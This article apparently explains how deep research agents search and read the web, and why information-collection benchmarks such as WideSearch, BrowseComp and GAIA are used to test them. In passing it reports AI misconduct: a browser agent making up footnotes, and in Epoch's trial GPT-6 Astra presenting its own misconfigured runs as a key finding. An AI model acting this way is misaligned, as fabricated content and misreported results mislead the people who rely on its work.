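# Deep research agents and why information collection is used to test AI agents

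## What a deep research agent is and how it works

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches the web repeatedly, reads the pages it finds and combines the information into an answer, a table or a cited report. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The model writes requests, such as search queries, because it cannot open web pages itself. Ordinary software runs each request and adds the result to the text the model works from next. Google released an early commercial version in December 2024, OpenAI followed in February 2025, and as of late 2026 the best-known chatbots all have such a mode. People use it for work that would otherwise take hours of browsing, such as comparing a firm's competitors or surveying a scientific literature.

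A chatbot without web access answers from memory, meaning what its model retained from training. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this memory is finite, that retraining costs too much to keep it current, and that models struggle with obscure facts. Single-shot retrieval partly solves these problems by running one search and giving the model the best passages to answer from. If that search returns poor results, the model has nothing better to use, whereas a deep research agent can try different search terms. This makes deep research slower. OpenAI's *Research with ChatGPT* (2026) gives a few seconds for ChatGPT's quick search and 5 to 30 minutes for deep research.

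A deep research agent mostly reads, while other agents act on websites by filling in forms or buying things. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the mode can read from a user's connected apps, such as Google Drive, but does not write to them. OpenAI previewed Operator, an agent that acts on websites, in January 2025, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption* mentions holiday planning among its uses.

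### The loop

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent to three actions. *Search* sends a query to a search engine and returns the top results, each with a title, an address and a short snippet. *Fetch* returns the content of the page at a given address. *Stop* ends the run.

At step *t* the agent has a history, which Yu and colleagues write as

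*h*ₜ = (*q*, *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₋₁)

where *q* is the user's question, the *o*'s are everything the agent has observed so far, and the *a*'s are the actions it has already taken. The model reads the history and picks an action, the action and its result join the history, and the loop goes round again. When it ends, the agent gives its answer together with an evidence set, the material it collected in support. For a report the formula is *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*), meaning that the model writes the report *r* from the question and a pool of collected documents *D*. The complete record of a run, with its queries, pages, reasoning and output, is its trajectory.

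Trajectories get long. MiroThinker-30B, an open model built for this kind of work, averaged between 42 and 62 steps per task across the four tests Yu and colleagues ran it on. Each choice depends on the whole history, so a misreading at step 5 can still affect what the agent does at step 40. The agent must also decide when to stop, because it gets no outside signal that the work is finished. Stopping at the wrong time is one of several errors that Yu and colleagues classify.

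*Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) defines deep research by the questions that require it rather than by the system's loop. A question qualifies if answering it means processing a large number of information units, each roughly a paragraph (search intensity), and if finding, processing or combining those units takes real reasoning (reasoning intensity). The typical threshold for search intensity is 20 units reached through at least 10 queries, compared with 3 to 5 units for older "multi-hop" questions, which join facts from a few documents. The threshold for reasoning intensity is more than ten minutes for an expert who has web search but does not already know the answer.

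On this view, the main task is gathering the claims that would go into a long report, and writing the report is optional. Whether a question counts as deep research also depends on what is already online. Listing the Oscar-winning films adapted from books by women takes substantial research, unless someone has already published that list and a single search can find it.

### One question, step by step

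Wong and colleagues give an example that suits the loop well. A student wants to start a full-time master's degree in civil engineering in 2026, and asks for the minimum grade point average at the eight Ivy League universities in the United States and the Group of Eight universities in Australia. The answer is a table with sixteen rows and four columns: country, university, alliance and minimum grade. With invented queries and findings, a run might go like this:

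1. The agent searches for "Group of Eight universities members". Ten results come back, with the group's own website near the top.
2. It fetches that site and notes the eight names. A similar search gives it the Ivy League.
3. It searches for "Cornell master of engineering civil minimum GPA 2026". The result list holds the department's admissions page, the graduate school's general rules and a forum where applicants trade guesses.
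4. It fetches the department's page, which has deadlines but no minimum grade.
5. It writes a note into its history: no figure on the department's page, try the graduate school.
6. It fetches the graduate school's page, finds the rule there and records it in Cornell's row, along with the address.
7. It moves on to Melbourne. The next query leads to a page that gives the entry requirement as an average mark in per cent, so the agent notes the scale as well as the number.
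8. With sixteen rows filled, it looks back over the table. One figure comes from an earlier admission year and another rests on a forum post. Two more searches replace the old figure but turn up nothing official for the other, so the agent marks that cell as unconfirmed and stops.

Each step is easy, but there are many of them. At one search and one fetch per university, the sixteen grades alone take 32 actions, well above the ten-query threshold of Java and colleagues. The task also comes close to their threshold of twenty information units, since sixteen grades and two membership lists make eighteen, before any page contradicts another. It is less clear that the task meets the threshold for reasoning intensity, which is ten minutes of an expert's time, whether spent on thinking or on tedious work. Java and colleagues exclude plain listings, such as the papers accepted at a conference, because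 they take too little reasoning. But their test includes questions that require checking 80 to 140 films, books or athletes against set criteria, so the university table probably counts as deep research, though only narrowly.

OpenAI's *Apresentamos a deep research* (2025), the Portuguese edition of its launch announcement, shows a real run. The agent has to find which nano-compound a 2012 conference paper in the journal *Scientific Reports* studied, given that the paper does not mention plasmons. It starts with a broad search, finds one conference paper that is about plasmons, and reaches a page that seems to block it. It looks for a cached copy, works out that the papers come from the 2012 spring meeting of the European Materials Research Society, and then goes through the candidates to exclude those about plasmons. It alternates between searches and page visits throughout, and often backtracks.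 Commercial agents can issue dozens of queries. At the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Java and colleagues reported that OpenAI's agent issued on average 64 independent queries, which widen a search, and 34 dependent ones, which deepen it. Google's issued 24 and 39, and Perplexity's 25 and 15.

### The parts

*DeepStress* (2026) uses the word "system" for a model together with its harness, which is the code and prompts that assemble the model's input text and run its tools. Much of an agent's behaviour can come from the harness. For instance, the standing instructions printed in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tell the agent to search for at least two to four rounds unless the question is extremely simple, and to treat an answer from a single source as insufficient. In July 2026, *SearchArt* still described most deep research systems as general-purpose models whose research skills come largely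 from such workflows.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The history has to fit inside the window, and web pages are long. In experiments by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, systems of several cooperating agents used 277,000 to 402,000 tokens per question. When a history outgrows the window, the harness has to summarise it or drop parts of it, and later steps can't use anything left out unless the agent finds it again.

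The search tool is usually an ordinary search engine that the harness calls through a programming interface. Wong and colleagues used Bing. The agent therefore depends on the engine's ranking, and it can find a page that never appears in the results only if another page links to it.

The page reader turns a web address into text. Some designs add a helper model that extracts the relevant passages, which saves room in the context window, but the main model never receives the rest of the page. The agent in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) has no page reader. Its search tool returns cleaned passages directly, for up to three queries at a time.

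A single agent does everything in one history. In a multi-agent design, a lead agent splits up the question and gives each helper a written brief. The helpers search in parallel, each in a separate context window, and return short reports, so their dead ends stay out of the lead agent's history. For the university table, sixteen helpers could take one university each. Wu and colleagues measure the length of such a run as the lead agent's own steps plus, for each round of delegation, the steps of the slowest helper. Suppose the lead agent takes 6 steps, fifteen helpers take 4 each, and one gets stuck and takes 9. Done one after another, the work would take 75 steps. In parallel it takes 15, the lead agent's 6 plus the slowest helper's 9, which is a fivefold speedup. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, Wu and colleagues measured speedups of only 1.4 to 1.7, perhaps because one clue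 there often depends on another. Helpers also raised the accuracy of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro from 67.4% to 75.3%. The smaller Ling-3-Flash benefited only after it was trained to delegate. Before that training, its accuracy slipped from 59% to 58% with helpers, and afterwards it rose from 66.5% to 73.5%.

That training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the choices in its better attempts are made more likely. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (2025) describes how the company's model learned this way to search, click, scroll and read files, using browsing tasks, some of which a computer could grade against a known answer. Wu and colleagues had their model try each question four times and compared each attempt's score with the group's average, so four equally good attempts teach it nothing. Rewarding only the final answer is crude, because a helper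 that gives a misleading report shares the credit if the lead agent recovers from it. They therefore used a second model to label each report helpful, neutral or harmful, so that helpful reports weren't penalised and harmful ones weren't rewarded. Accuracy on BrowseComp was 73.5%, compared with 71.0% with shared credit. Live searches cost money, so developers often train on a stored copy of the web. *MetaResearcher* (2026) reports that one such project made 73 million tool calls at no extra charge per call, but argues that an agent trained on frozen pages never meets information that changes or contradicts itself.

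### From WebGPT to the products of 2026

Yu and colleagues trace deep research agents back to WebGPT, a 2021 system in which OpenAI researchers trained a language model to answer questions using a browser. In ReAct, a 2022 method, models alternate between written reasoning and actions. Many later agents, including several of those above, follow the same pattern.

Commercial products followed quickly. On 11 December 2024, Google added Deep Research to the paid version of its Gemini chatbot. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) describes how the agent drew up a research plan for the user to revise or approve, then searched, read and searched again based on what it had learned. OpenAI released its version on 2 February 2025, first to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It ran on a form of OpenAI's o3 model, which was then unreleased. Perplexity and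 xAI launched theirs soon afterwards, and programmers at Hugging Face and elsewhere built open versions.

OpenAI has since changed its product several times. In July 2025 it also offered deep research inside ChatGPT agent, which has a visual browser, so a single product can now both read and act. Since February 2026 users have been able to limit a search to sites they trust, connect other data sources, and interrupt a run to redirect it. Reinforcement learning has also spread to general models, so flagship models now learn the search skills that once needed a special product. *SearchEyes* (2026) calls it the standard way to train strong agents and lists Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained this way.

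In a small trial in October 2026, Mikah Sargent, who presents the podcast *Hands-On AI*, asked four deep research products about fitting a heat pump in a Sacramento home, including the rebates and tax credits. TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) gives run times of four to seven minutes and between 7 and 50 sources per report. ChatGPT's deep research mode got the tax credit wrong. Its ordinary search, run for comparison, took two and a half minutes, cited 12 sources and got the key facts right. One question is too few to rank the products, but the time and number of sources show that ChatGPT's ordinary search already does more than single-shot retrieval.

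### What comes out, and how testers score it

Wong and colleagues divide the work by what makes it hard for a person. In a hidden-fact task, such as the nano-compound question, the answer is one short fact that is hard to find and easy to check. In a table task, such as the universities question, a person could do every part, but the volume is overwhelming. In a report task, the hard part is writing the answer well, and no single text is correct. For example, Yu and colleagues used a question asking for evidence for or against the idea that an airport with 500,000 passengers a year has measurable effects on its region. The same loop produces all three outputs, although the field's terms are unsettled. Yu and colleagues use "deep research" only for reports and call fact-finding "deep search".

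For facts and tables, testers prepare a reference answer in advance, and people check it. Precision is the share of the agent's results that are correct, and recall is the share of the expected results that the agent returned. Suppose an agent returns 14 rows for the university question and 12 are correct. Its precision is 12 out of 14, or 86%, and its recall is 12 of the 16 expected rows, or 75%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, here 80%. The success rate is much stricter because it counts only tasks with no errors or omissions, so this table would count as a failure.

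Java and colleagues count evidence when they calculate precision and recall. They treat an answer as a list of claims, each with supporting sub-claims, and multiply each claim's score by the score of its support. An agent that names the right material but cites a nonexistent paper gets zero for that claim. They score answers this way because a correct answer without a real source may come from memory, and an agent that relies on memory would probably fail on a question whose answer it had never seen.

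When there are thousands of cells to check, testers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another system's output, to decide such things as whether "Univ. of Melbourne" matches "The University of Melbourne". Wu and colleagues, for example, used DeepSeek V4 Pro to pick out each final answer and decide whether it meant the same as the reference answer. A report has no such reference answer, so testers commonly give the judge a rubric, a list of separate criteria that experts have usually written. For the airport question, one criterion might be that the report gives employment figures for an airport of similar size, and another that it addresses the evidence against the idea. Rubrics can also supply the reward in training, as they did for DR-Tulu, an open model that writes long cited answers.

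## Why information collection is used to test agents, and the objections

Many testers judge an agent by asking it to collect information, rather than to write a program, win a game or book a flight. Wong and colleagues, whose WideSearch test consists of table tasks, call this kind of work "not hard, just huge". For example, a financial analyst might need the key figures for every company in a sector, or a job seeker might want every vacancy that meets certain criteria. Either could do this by hand with enough time.

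The case for testing agents this way draws on Wong and colleagues' design principles and on what OpenAI and other testers have written. It has seven premises:

1. The work takes people hours, which gives a human yardstick.
2. The difficulty lies in volume and persistence more than in expertise, so a failure reveals something about the agent's planning and care.
3. Checking a fact often costs far less than finding it.
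4. Testers can give partial credit and can make a task larger or smaller, which produces a graded scale.
5. The answers go beyond what a model remembers, so the agent has to use its tools.
6. The tools mostly read, so a test does little harm.
7. People want this work done.

### Human hours as a yardstick

People needed more than two hours on average for a WideSearch task, so an agent that finishes one in ten minutes has an obvious point of comparison. Testers get such figures in several ways. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, compare three tests that imitate paid work:

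| Test | Tasks | Average human time | How testers got the time | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Experts did the tasks | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | Experts did some of the tasks | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | Freelancers reported their hours | 4% |

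Timing experts at work gives the most reliable number. Self-reports are less reliable, although Brand and Burnham found that the freelancers' hours matched their pay fairly well. Guesses made after seeing the finished product are the weakest. The newsletter Understanding AI asked 19 readers to judge reports from OpenAI's deep research, but not to write any themselves. Most estimated that a comparable report would take a person at least ten hours.

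Even when measured well, the time a person needs for a task may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) grouped expert-level tasks by the hours a person would need and by estimated economic value, and plotted the agent's pass rate for each group. The Decoder's *OpenAI's deep research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes* puts the pass rate at just over 20% for tasks of one to three hours and at 13 to 14% for longer ones, with no further fall between the four-to-six-hour group and the seven-to-nine-hour group. Economic value separated the tasks better, with a pass rate of almost 20% for low-value tasks and about 9% for high-value ones. OpenAI concluded that what is difficult for models differs from what is time-consuming for people.

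That was one model in early 2025, and the post does not state how many tasks each group held. But the three tests in the table also suggest that hours are a poor predictor of difficulty. APEX-Agents tasks take experts the least time of the three, yet its top score was less than half of GDPval's. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since GDPval counts how often experts rate the AI's work at least as good as a person's, while APEX-Agents uses a model judge with a rubric. APEX-Agents also reworked its tasks to make them harder for models and surrounded them with irrelevant files, neither of which necessarily adds much to an expert's time.

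The hours a person needs are a better guide to difficulty when the tasks are of the same kind. A table of 32 universities takes a person about twice as long as a table of 16, and it gives an agent twice as many chances to lose its place. Those hours are also an upper limit on the time an agent could save, even if they are a poor measure of difficulty.

### Volume, persistence and the meaning of a failure

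When an agent gets a hard chemistry question wrong, a tester can't easily tell whether it lacked knowledge or was careless. The cause of an error is easier to identify in the table of minimum grades at sixteen universities, because filling in a cell only requires reading an admissions page. If the agent returns only twelve universities, it probably lost track of its list, gave up on a page too early or stopped before it had finished. These faults of planning and care would do as much damage in work that is harder to score.

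However, the agent may also have missed a row because its search engine never returned the right page. The *Vals Web Search Index* (2026) measures how much the choice of search tool affects agents' scores. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, set agents 450 finance questions and 208 legal ones. It removed the specialist databases that the original tests provide, so web search was the only source of outside information. It changed only the search tool and kept the model and the rest of the harness the same. In finance, agents scored 6.5 points higher with Exa, an independent search tool, than with the model developers' own tools. On market analysis alone, the average rose from 36% to 54%. In law, the change made no measurable difference.

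A tester who compares two agents with different search tools may mistake a better search engine for better planning. Giving every agent the same tool mostly solves this problem, but the score then shows only how well each agent works with that tool.

An agent's score is also a poor guide to its persistence. OpenAI found that its agent passed more tasks when it could make more tool calls, but the link between tool calls and scores is weaker across different models. On Vals AI's legal questions, GPT-5.6 Sol made a median of about 100 searches per task with a tool called Keenable, while the median for all models using their developers' own search was 16. But Claude Fable 5 got the best legal score, 49.0%, using Anthropic's own search.

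An agent can also fail at tedious work for reasons that have little to do with planning. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho describes moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, about two hours of "boring grunt work". Claude, running in a browser extension, could not copy the whole text and resorted to reading it one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Making up footnotes is careless, but Claude's problem was operating a screen, a known weakness. Ho cites the evaluator METR's finding that the tasks AI can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter when they require visual use of a computer.

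A deep research agent usually receives pages as text, which avoids most of that. If it is still unclear why a row is missing, the trajectory often shows whether the agent opened the right page and overlooked the figure or never opened it.

### Finding a fact and checking it

The nano-compound question from OpenAI's launch shows why testers like factual questions. The agent needed a long search to answer it, but a person can check the answer by opening just one paper, confirming which compound it studied and searching the text for "plasmon".

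The time saved by checking answers instead of finding them grows with the number of entries in a table. Suppose a person needs eight minutes to find a university's minimum grade and one minute to confirm it on a page whose address the agent has recorded. Finding all sixteen grades would take 128 minutes, while checking them would take 16. A tester can save even more time by preparing a reference answer once and having software compare any number of agents' answers with it.

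But this covers only what the agent returned. A checker can calculate precision from the agent's output and its sources. Recall also requires the number of items that should have been there, which the output doesn't show. That number is easy to get for the university table, because both alliances publish their membership and a checker can count the sixteen members. But nobody publishes a list of every vacancy that suits a particular job seeker. A checker can be sure that one is missing only by finding it, so checking completeness can take about as much work as repeating the search.

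Hidden-fact tasks have a smaller version of this problem. It takes a minute to confirm that a paper fits the clues, but making sure it is the only one requires looking through the rest.

A checker can estimate how many items are missing with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two people search separately. Suppose the first finds 40 items, the second finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists. The second person has found 28 of the first person's 40, or 70%. If that person also found 70% of all the items, the total is 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50. The two lists together hold 47 different items, so about three are missing. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. Two people who use the same search engine will tend to miss the same obscure items, so the true number missing is probably higher than three.

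Reference answers therefore take a lot of labour. On average, five people contributed to each GDPval task. AI tests in general still contain mistakes. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reached a verdict on four AI benchmarks in its latest reviews and judged three of them flawed. Four others did not provide enough information for a verdict.

A faulty reference answer can make a worse agent score higher than a better one. Suppose 50 items meet the conditions, but the people who wrote the reference answer found only 45. An agent that returns all 50 gets a precision of 90% and an F1 of 95%, while an agent that misses the same five items gets 100% on both. This hardly mattered when agents were much less thorough than the people writing the answers, but it matters more as agents catch up. Testers can limit the problem by having a person check any extra rows that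 several agents return, though this brings back some of the labour that the reference answer was supposed to save.

### Partial credit and task size

A tester can give credit for each of the 64 cells in the university table. Scoring only perfect tables would lose most of the information in the result. If an agent gets each cell right 95% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect table is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. At 99% per cell, the chance is still only 53%. As agents improve, the success rate therefore stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Wong and colleagues saw this in 2025, when the single agents they tested had success rates between 0.4% and 4.5%, while their item F1, which counts cells, ranged from 41% to 58%.

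A tester can also vary the size of the task, asking the same question about 8, 16 or 160 universities to see when the agent starts to leave out rows. With most other kinds of task, making a question harder also changes its subject.

In some professions, though, partial credit is misleading. *Legal Research Bench*, the source of Vals AI's legal questions, uses questions that practising lawyers wrote and reviewed, each with a model answer and a rubric. An answer scores 100% if it satisfies every rubric item and zero otherwise. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continued training of large models, explains that this rule is used because a partly correct legal answer can look sound while leaving out a critical point. If an agent finds nine relevant cases but misses the tenth, which overruled them, a client who relies on the answer is worse off than one who got no answer.

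Vals AI uses a compromise for its finance questions. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers that any satisfactory answer must have. An answer that fails one scores zero; otherwise it earns partial credit. A tester could do the same with a table, for example by giving no credit for a row that names the wrong university.

An agent can fairly be scored by the share of rubric items it passes or by the share of answers it gets fully right, but the choice makes a large difference to how capable it looks. Vals AI's legal rubrics have about 9.5 items on average. If Claude Fable 5 passed each item independently, it would need to pass about 93% of them to get 49% of its answers fully right, since 0.93^9.5 is about 0.5. Failures probably cluster in the harder questions, which would make the real figure lower than 93%.

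### Answers that a model does not remember

Wong and colleagues designed their tasks so that no model could solve them from memory alone, because a test of research skill has to make the agent do research. Asking for many facts helps, since a model may well remember the minimum grade at one famous university but is unlikely to remember sixteen such grades for the right admission year.

Their design principles also require answers that stay the same over time, so that the reference answer doesn't go out of date. These two requirements conflict, because a fact that has been stable for years has had years to appear in training data, and each new model trains on more text than the last. Asking about last month's company filings keeps the model from answering from memory, but testers have to replace the questions regularly because next year's models will have trained on text about those filings.

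Testers can measure the problem by giving the same questions to the model with its tools switched off. If it scores 10% without them and 60% with them, most of the result comes from research. Testers can also require a real source for each claim, as Java and colleagues do. Neither method is perfect. An agent may remember an answer and then search for a page that supports it, which is a useful skill but a different one from discovering the answer. An agent may also find the test's answers online while searching, which is called search-time contamination.

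### Tools that mostly read

When Ho tried to have ChatGPT move an article, its cursor at one point hovered over the button that would have sent the post, with garbled footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and could step in. Anyone who tests agents that act on websites has to build a copy of the website or accept such risks.

Deep research agents are easier to test safely because they mostly read, although OpenAI's 2025 model can also write and run Python code to analyse data. A mistake normally wastes time and money but doesn't change anything in the outside world. This also lets testers repeat each task several times, which they need to do because an agent's results vary from run to run.

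Agents can waste a lot of searches and money. In a few runs on Vals AI's questions, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 1,000 searches before it answered, and its most expensive legal tasks with Keenable cost around $281 each. Such runs also burden websites. Reading tools can leak information too, because search queries go to an outside company, and an agent with access to someone's files could include private details in them.

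Another limit remains even with safer tools, because a test in which an agent can do little harm gives little evidence about whether it would avoid harm if it had the chance to do some. An agent that collects grades carefully may or may not be careful when it can also publish.

### Test scores and paid work

People want information collected for them. OpenAI built deep research for work in finance, science, policy and engineering, and also for shoppers comparing cars or appliances. Seven of the 19 readers of Understanding AI who tried it judged its report to be at or near the level of an experienced professional in their field. It is less clear whether a high score on a collection test means an agent can do a job that someone would pay for.

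Ho is sceptical about AI benchmarks in general for this reason. Testers want to run them quickly and automatically, so they choose clean tasks with a definite end, which Ho compares to searching under a streetlight because the light is there. AI matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the test came out, but the effect on the economy remained small. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval and similar tests give the agent a single complete instruction, whereas real clients change their requests halfway through and real employers have policies and plans that nobody has written into the question. They expect agents to become more useful as scores rise, but mainly for separate tasks that people can hand over, with people spending more of their own time on planning and checking.

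#### The Epoch Automation Reports

Epoch AI then followed Ho's suggestion on a larger scale by testing AI on its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas. According to Mantell and Stewart, three areas involved research: short research reports, research on AI data centres, and research design. The other two were graphic design and building interactive data tools. Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

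In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, meaning that their work met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues count a task at that level as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. They also warn that the score does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria first.

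In research design, models came up with promising directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In graphic design, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one.

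The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, so their performance differed within research as well as between research and design. Once someone has decided which items count and which details to record, collecting them is mostly well-defined work. GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake. It had the data but misinterpreted it, which a table task with a fixed reference answer would not have caught.

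Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI masters, the average will cover only the remaining work and understate how much AI can do at Epoch overall. In an update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on the remaining work, and none met the standard for employees.

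The Remote Labor Index uses a similar standard, which is whether a paying client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models automate substantially more of these freelance projects than earlier ones, so the 4% figure from February 2026 is out of date. However, most of these projects are visual and have little to do with collecting information.

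#### Finance and law

The *Vals Web Search Index* is closer to what deep research agents do. Its finance questions imitate the work of equity analysts, and both halves of the test require the agent to gather material from the web. As of 21 October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol with Keenable led with 49.1%, averaging $8.84 and six and a half minutes per task. Claude Fable 5 with Exa scored 48.5% at an average of $3.48 per task. The ranking did not yet include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, so the best agents at the end of 2026 may well do better.

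Results vary widely with the type of question. With the developers' own search tools, the models averaged 67.5% on general quantitative questions and 17.8% on financial modelling. Better search improved results on market analysis, but no search tool brought financial modelling up to 20%. The main difficulty is presumably building the financial model from the figures rather than finding them.

The legal results suggest that AI still has trouble with collection as well as judgement. With the same search tools, the models averaged 48.5% on interpreting regulatory frameworks but only 25% on questions about where courts agree and disagree. The court questions resemble a table task, because the agent has to cover many courts and an omission can change the answer. There are few of these questions, and the margin of error is about six points either way, but the gap is 23.5 points.

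#### The cost of checking at work

At work, an agent saves time only if checking and repairing its output takes less time than doing the job. The sixteen grades in the earlier example take 128 minutes by hand. If checking them takes 16 minutes, and four are wrong and take eight minutes each to replace, the user spends 48 minutes and saves 80. But if the user needs every suitable vacancy, the check must include a fresh search for missing items, which may take as long as the original job and eliminate the saving.

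The asymmetry between finding and checking therefore matters to users as much as to testers. It also explains why an agent at 65% can be useful to one person and worthless to another. Someone who wants a few good leads can throw away the bad ones in minutes, but someone who has to vouch for the whole list can't.

### Which premises hold for which kind of task

Table tasks fit the argument best, which is unsurprising given that Wong and colleagues worked out much of it with such tasks in mind.

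| Premise | Hidden-fact tasks | Table tasks | Report tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours give a yardstick | Weakly: a lucky search can end the task early | Yes, for tables of the same kind | Weakly: the time depends on how good the report has to be |
| Difficulty lies in volume and persistence | Persistence, yes; volume, less so | Yes, if all agents have the same search tool | Only for the gathering; selecting and writing take judgement |
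| Checking is cheap | Yes, unless a second answer fits the clues | Yes for each cell; no for completeness, unless a full list exists | For single cited facts, but not for the report as a whole |
| Partial credit gives a graded scale | Only across many tasks | Yes, where a partly correct table is still useful | Through a rubric, whose weights are a matter of opinion |
| The agent must use its tools | Yes, while the fact stays obscure | Mostly, because of the volume | Partly: a model can write much of a plausible report from memory |
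| Tests do little harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People want the work done | Least: few people need puzzles solved | Yes, usually as a first step in a larger job | Yes, if the judgement is sound |

Hidden-fact tasks and report tasks have nearly opposite strengths. A tester can score the nano-compound answer in seconds, but hardly anyone would pay for it. A company might pay well for a report on whether a regional airport would help its business, but two experts could disagree about whether the report is any good.

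## Tests that ask for one hidden fact

Hidden-fact questions are quick to score because their writers start with a short fact they already know. They then describe it so indirectly that no single search leads to it.

### Building a question backwards

Suppose a writer reads an obituary of Ines Falk, an invented composer who studied the organ, wrote the theme for a children's television series and later ran a bakery with a brother. A question that named the series would be too easy, because a search for the title would lead straight to Falk. So the writer removes every name, adds details from other pages and asks, "Which composer wrote the theme for a 1970s children's series that ran for fewer than ten episodes, studied the organ in a city whose cathedral had lost its spire in a storm, and later ran a bakery with a sibling?"

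The writer then pastes the question into a search engine. If Falk turns up, the writer has to make a clue vaguer, perhaps by replacing "a bakery" with "a food business". The writer also tries the question on current AI models. Finally, the answer has to be short enough to compare with a reference answer and unlikely to change. The composer of an old theme is a safe choice, unlike the bakery's present owner.

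Anyone who has the name can check it against the obituary, an episode guide and a history of the cathedral, which might take six minutes. Without the name, a person could go through a list of short-lived children's series. If there are 600 of them and each composer takes a minute to look up, finding Falk would take five hours on average. Someone who starts with obituaries of bakers might find Falk in ten minutes, so the time depends heavily on which clue the person searches first.

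### GAIA, BrowseComp and two Chinese tests

GAIA is the oldest of the well-known tests and the least like a puzzle. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people. People got 92% right, while GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reproduces a question that asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need, at record pace, to run the distance to the Moon at its closest. The agent has to look up two figures, divide and round. The question names the Wikipedia page to use for the distance, so the answer doesn't depend on the source.

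GAIA has three levels. According to *AIOS* (2024), Level 1 questions take up to five steps and few tools, Level 2 questions take five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions take long sequences of steps. Some questions involve spreadsheets, images or audio, so an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to searching. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) describes the grading as an exact match with a single reference answer. This takes little effort and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but an agent that does the Kipchoge calculation correctly and gives the result in hours instead of thousands of hours gets no credit.

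OpenAI's BrowseComp is closer to the Falk example. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that human trainers wrote BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, on subjects from entertainment to geography. The trainers confirmed that existing models, including an early version of OpenAI's deep research, could not solve them. A low score for one of those models therefore partly reflects how the trainers chose the questions.

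*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp. *MARINE* (2025) describes its questions as needing several reasoning steps over a large collection of documents. The other Chinese test, xbench-DeepSearch, is part of *xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a family of tests designed around professional work. *BrowseMaster* (2025) calls xbench-DeepSearch a dynamic test of tool use in search, meaning that its makers renew the questions.

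A model usually grades the answers in all three of these tests, but the choice of model varies. *BrowseMaster* used xVerify-9B, a small model built for grading, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7 for BrowseComp. *BrowseMaster* also used a model to grade GAIA, so even GAIA scores don't always come from exact matching.

Cost also affects how well results can be compared. The full BrowseComp is expensive for university groups, so *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* used 120 of its questions, 60 for development and 60 for validation. A score of 50% on 60 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Results also depend on the harness. On GAIA's 165 public questions, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 in one harness, at a cost of $666, and 57.6% in another, at $1,686, although the first run also used a higher reasoning setting.

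### DeepSearchQA, between one fact and a list

An agent that finds Falk can stop, because only one person fits every clue. If the question asked for every composer who fits, the agent would have no such sign that its search was complete. Many questions in DeepSearchQA, which Google DeepMind describes as 900 hand-crafted prompts in 17 fields, do ask for a set of items, although each item is still a short fact that a judge can compare with a reference.

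*DeepSearchQA* (2026) names three abilities that tests with a single answer tend to miss. The agent must build a list from many sources when no single page has all of it. It must also recognise duplicates, since listing "Ines Falk" and "I. Falk-Moreau" as two people lowers precision, and decide when to stop without knowing how many items exist. Inflated lists were a common failure in the paper's experiments.

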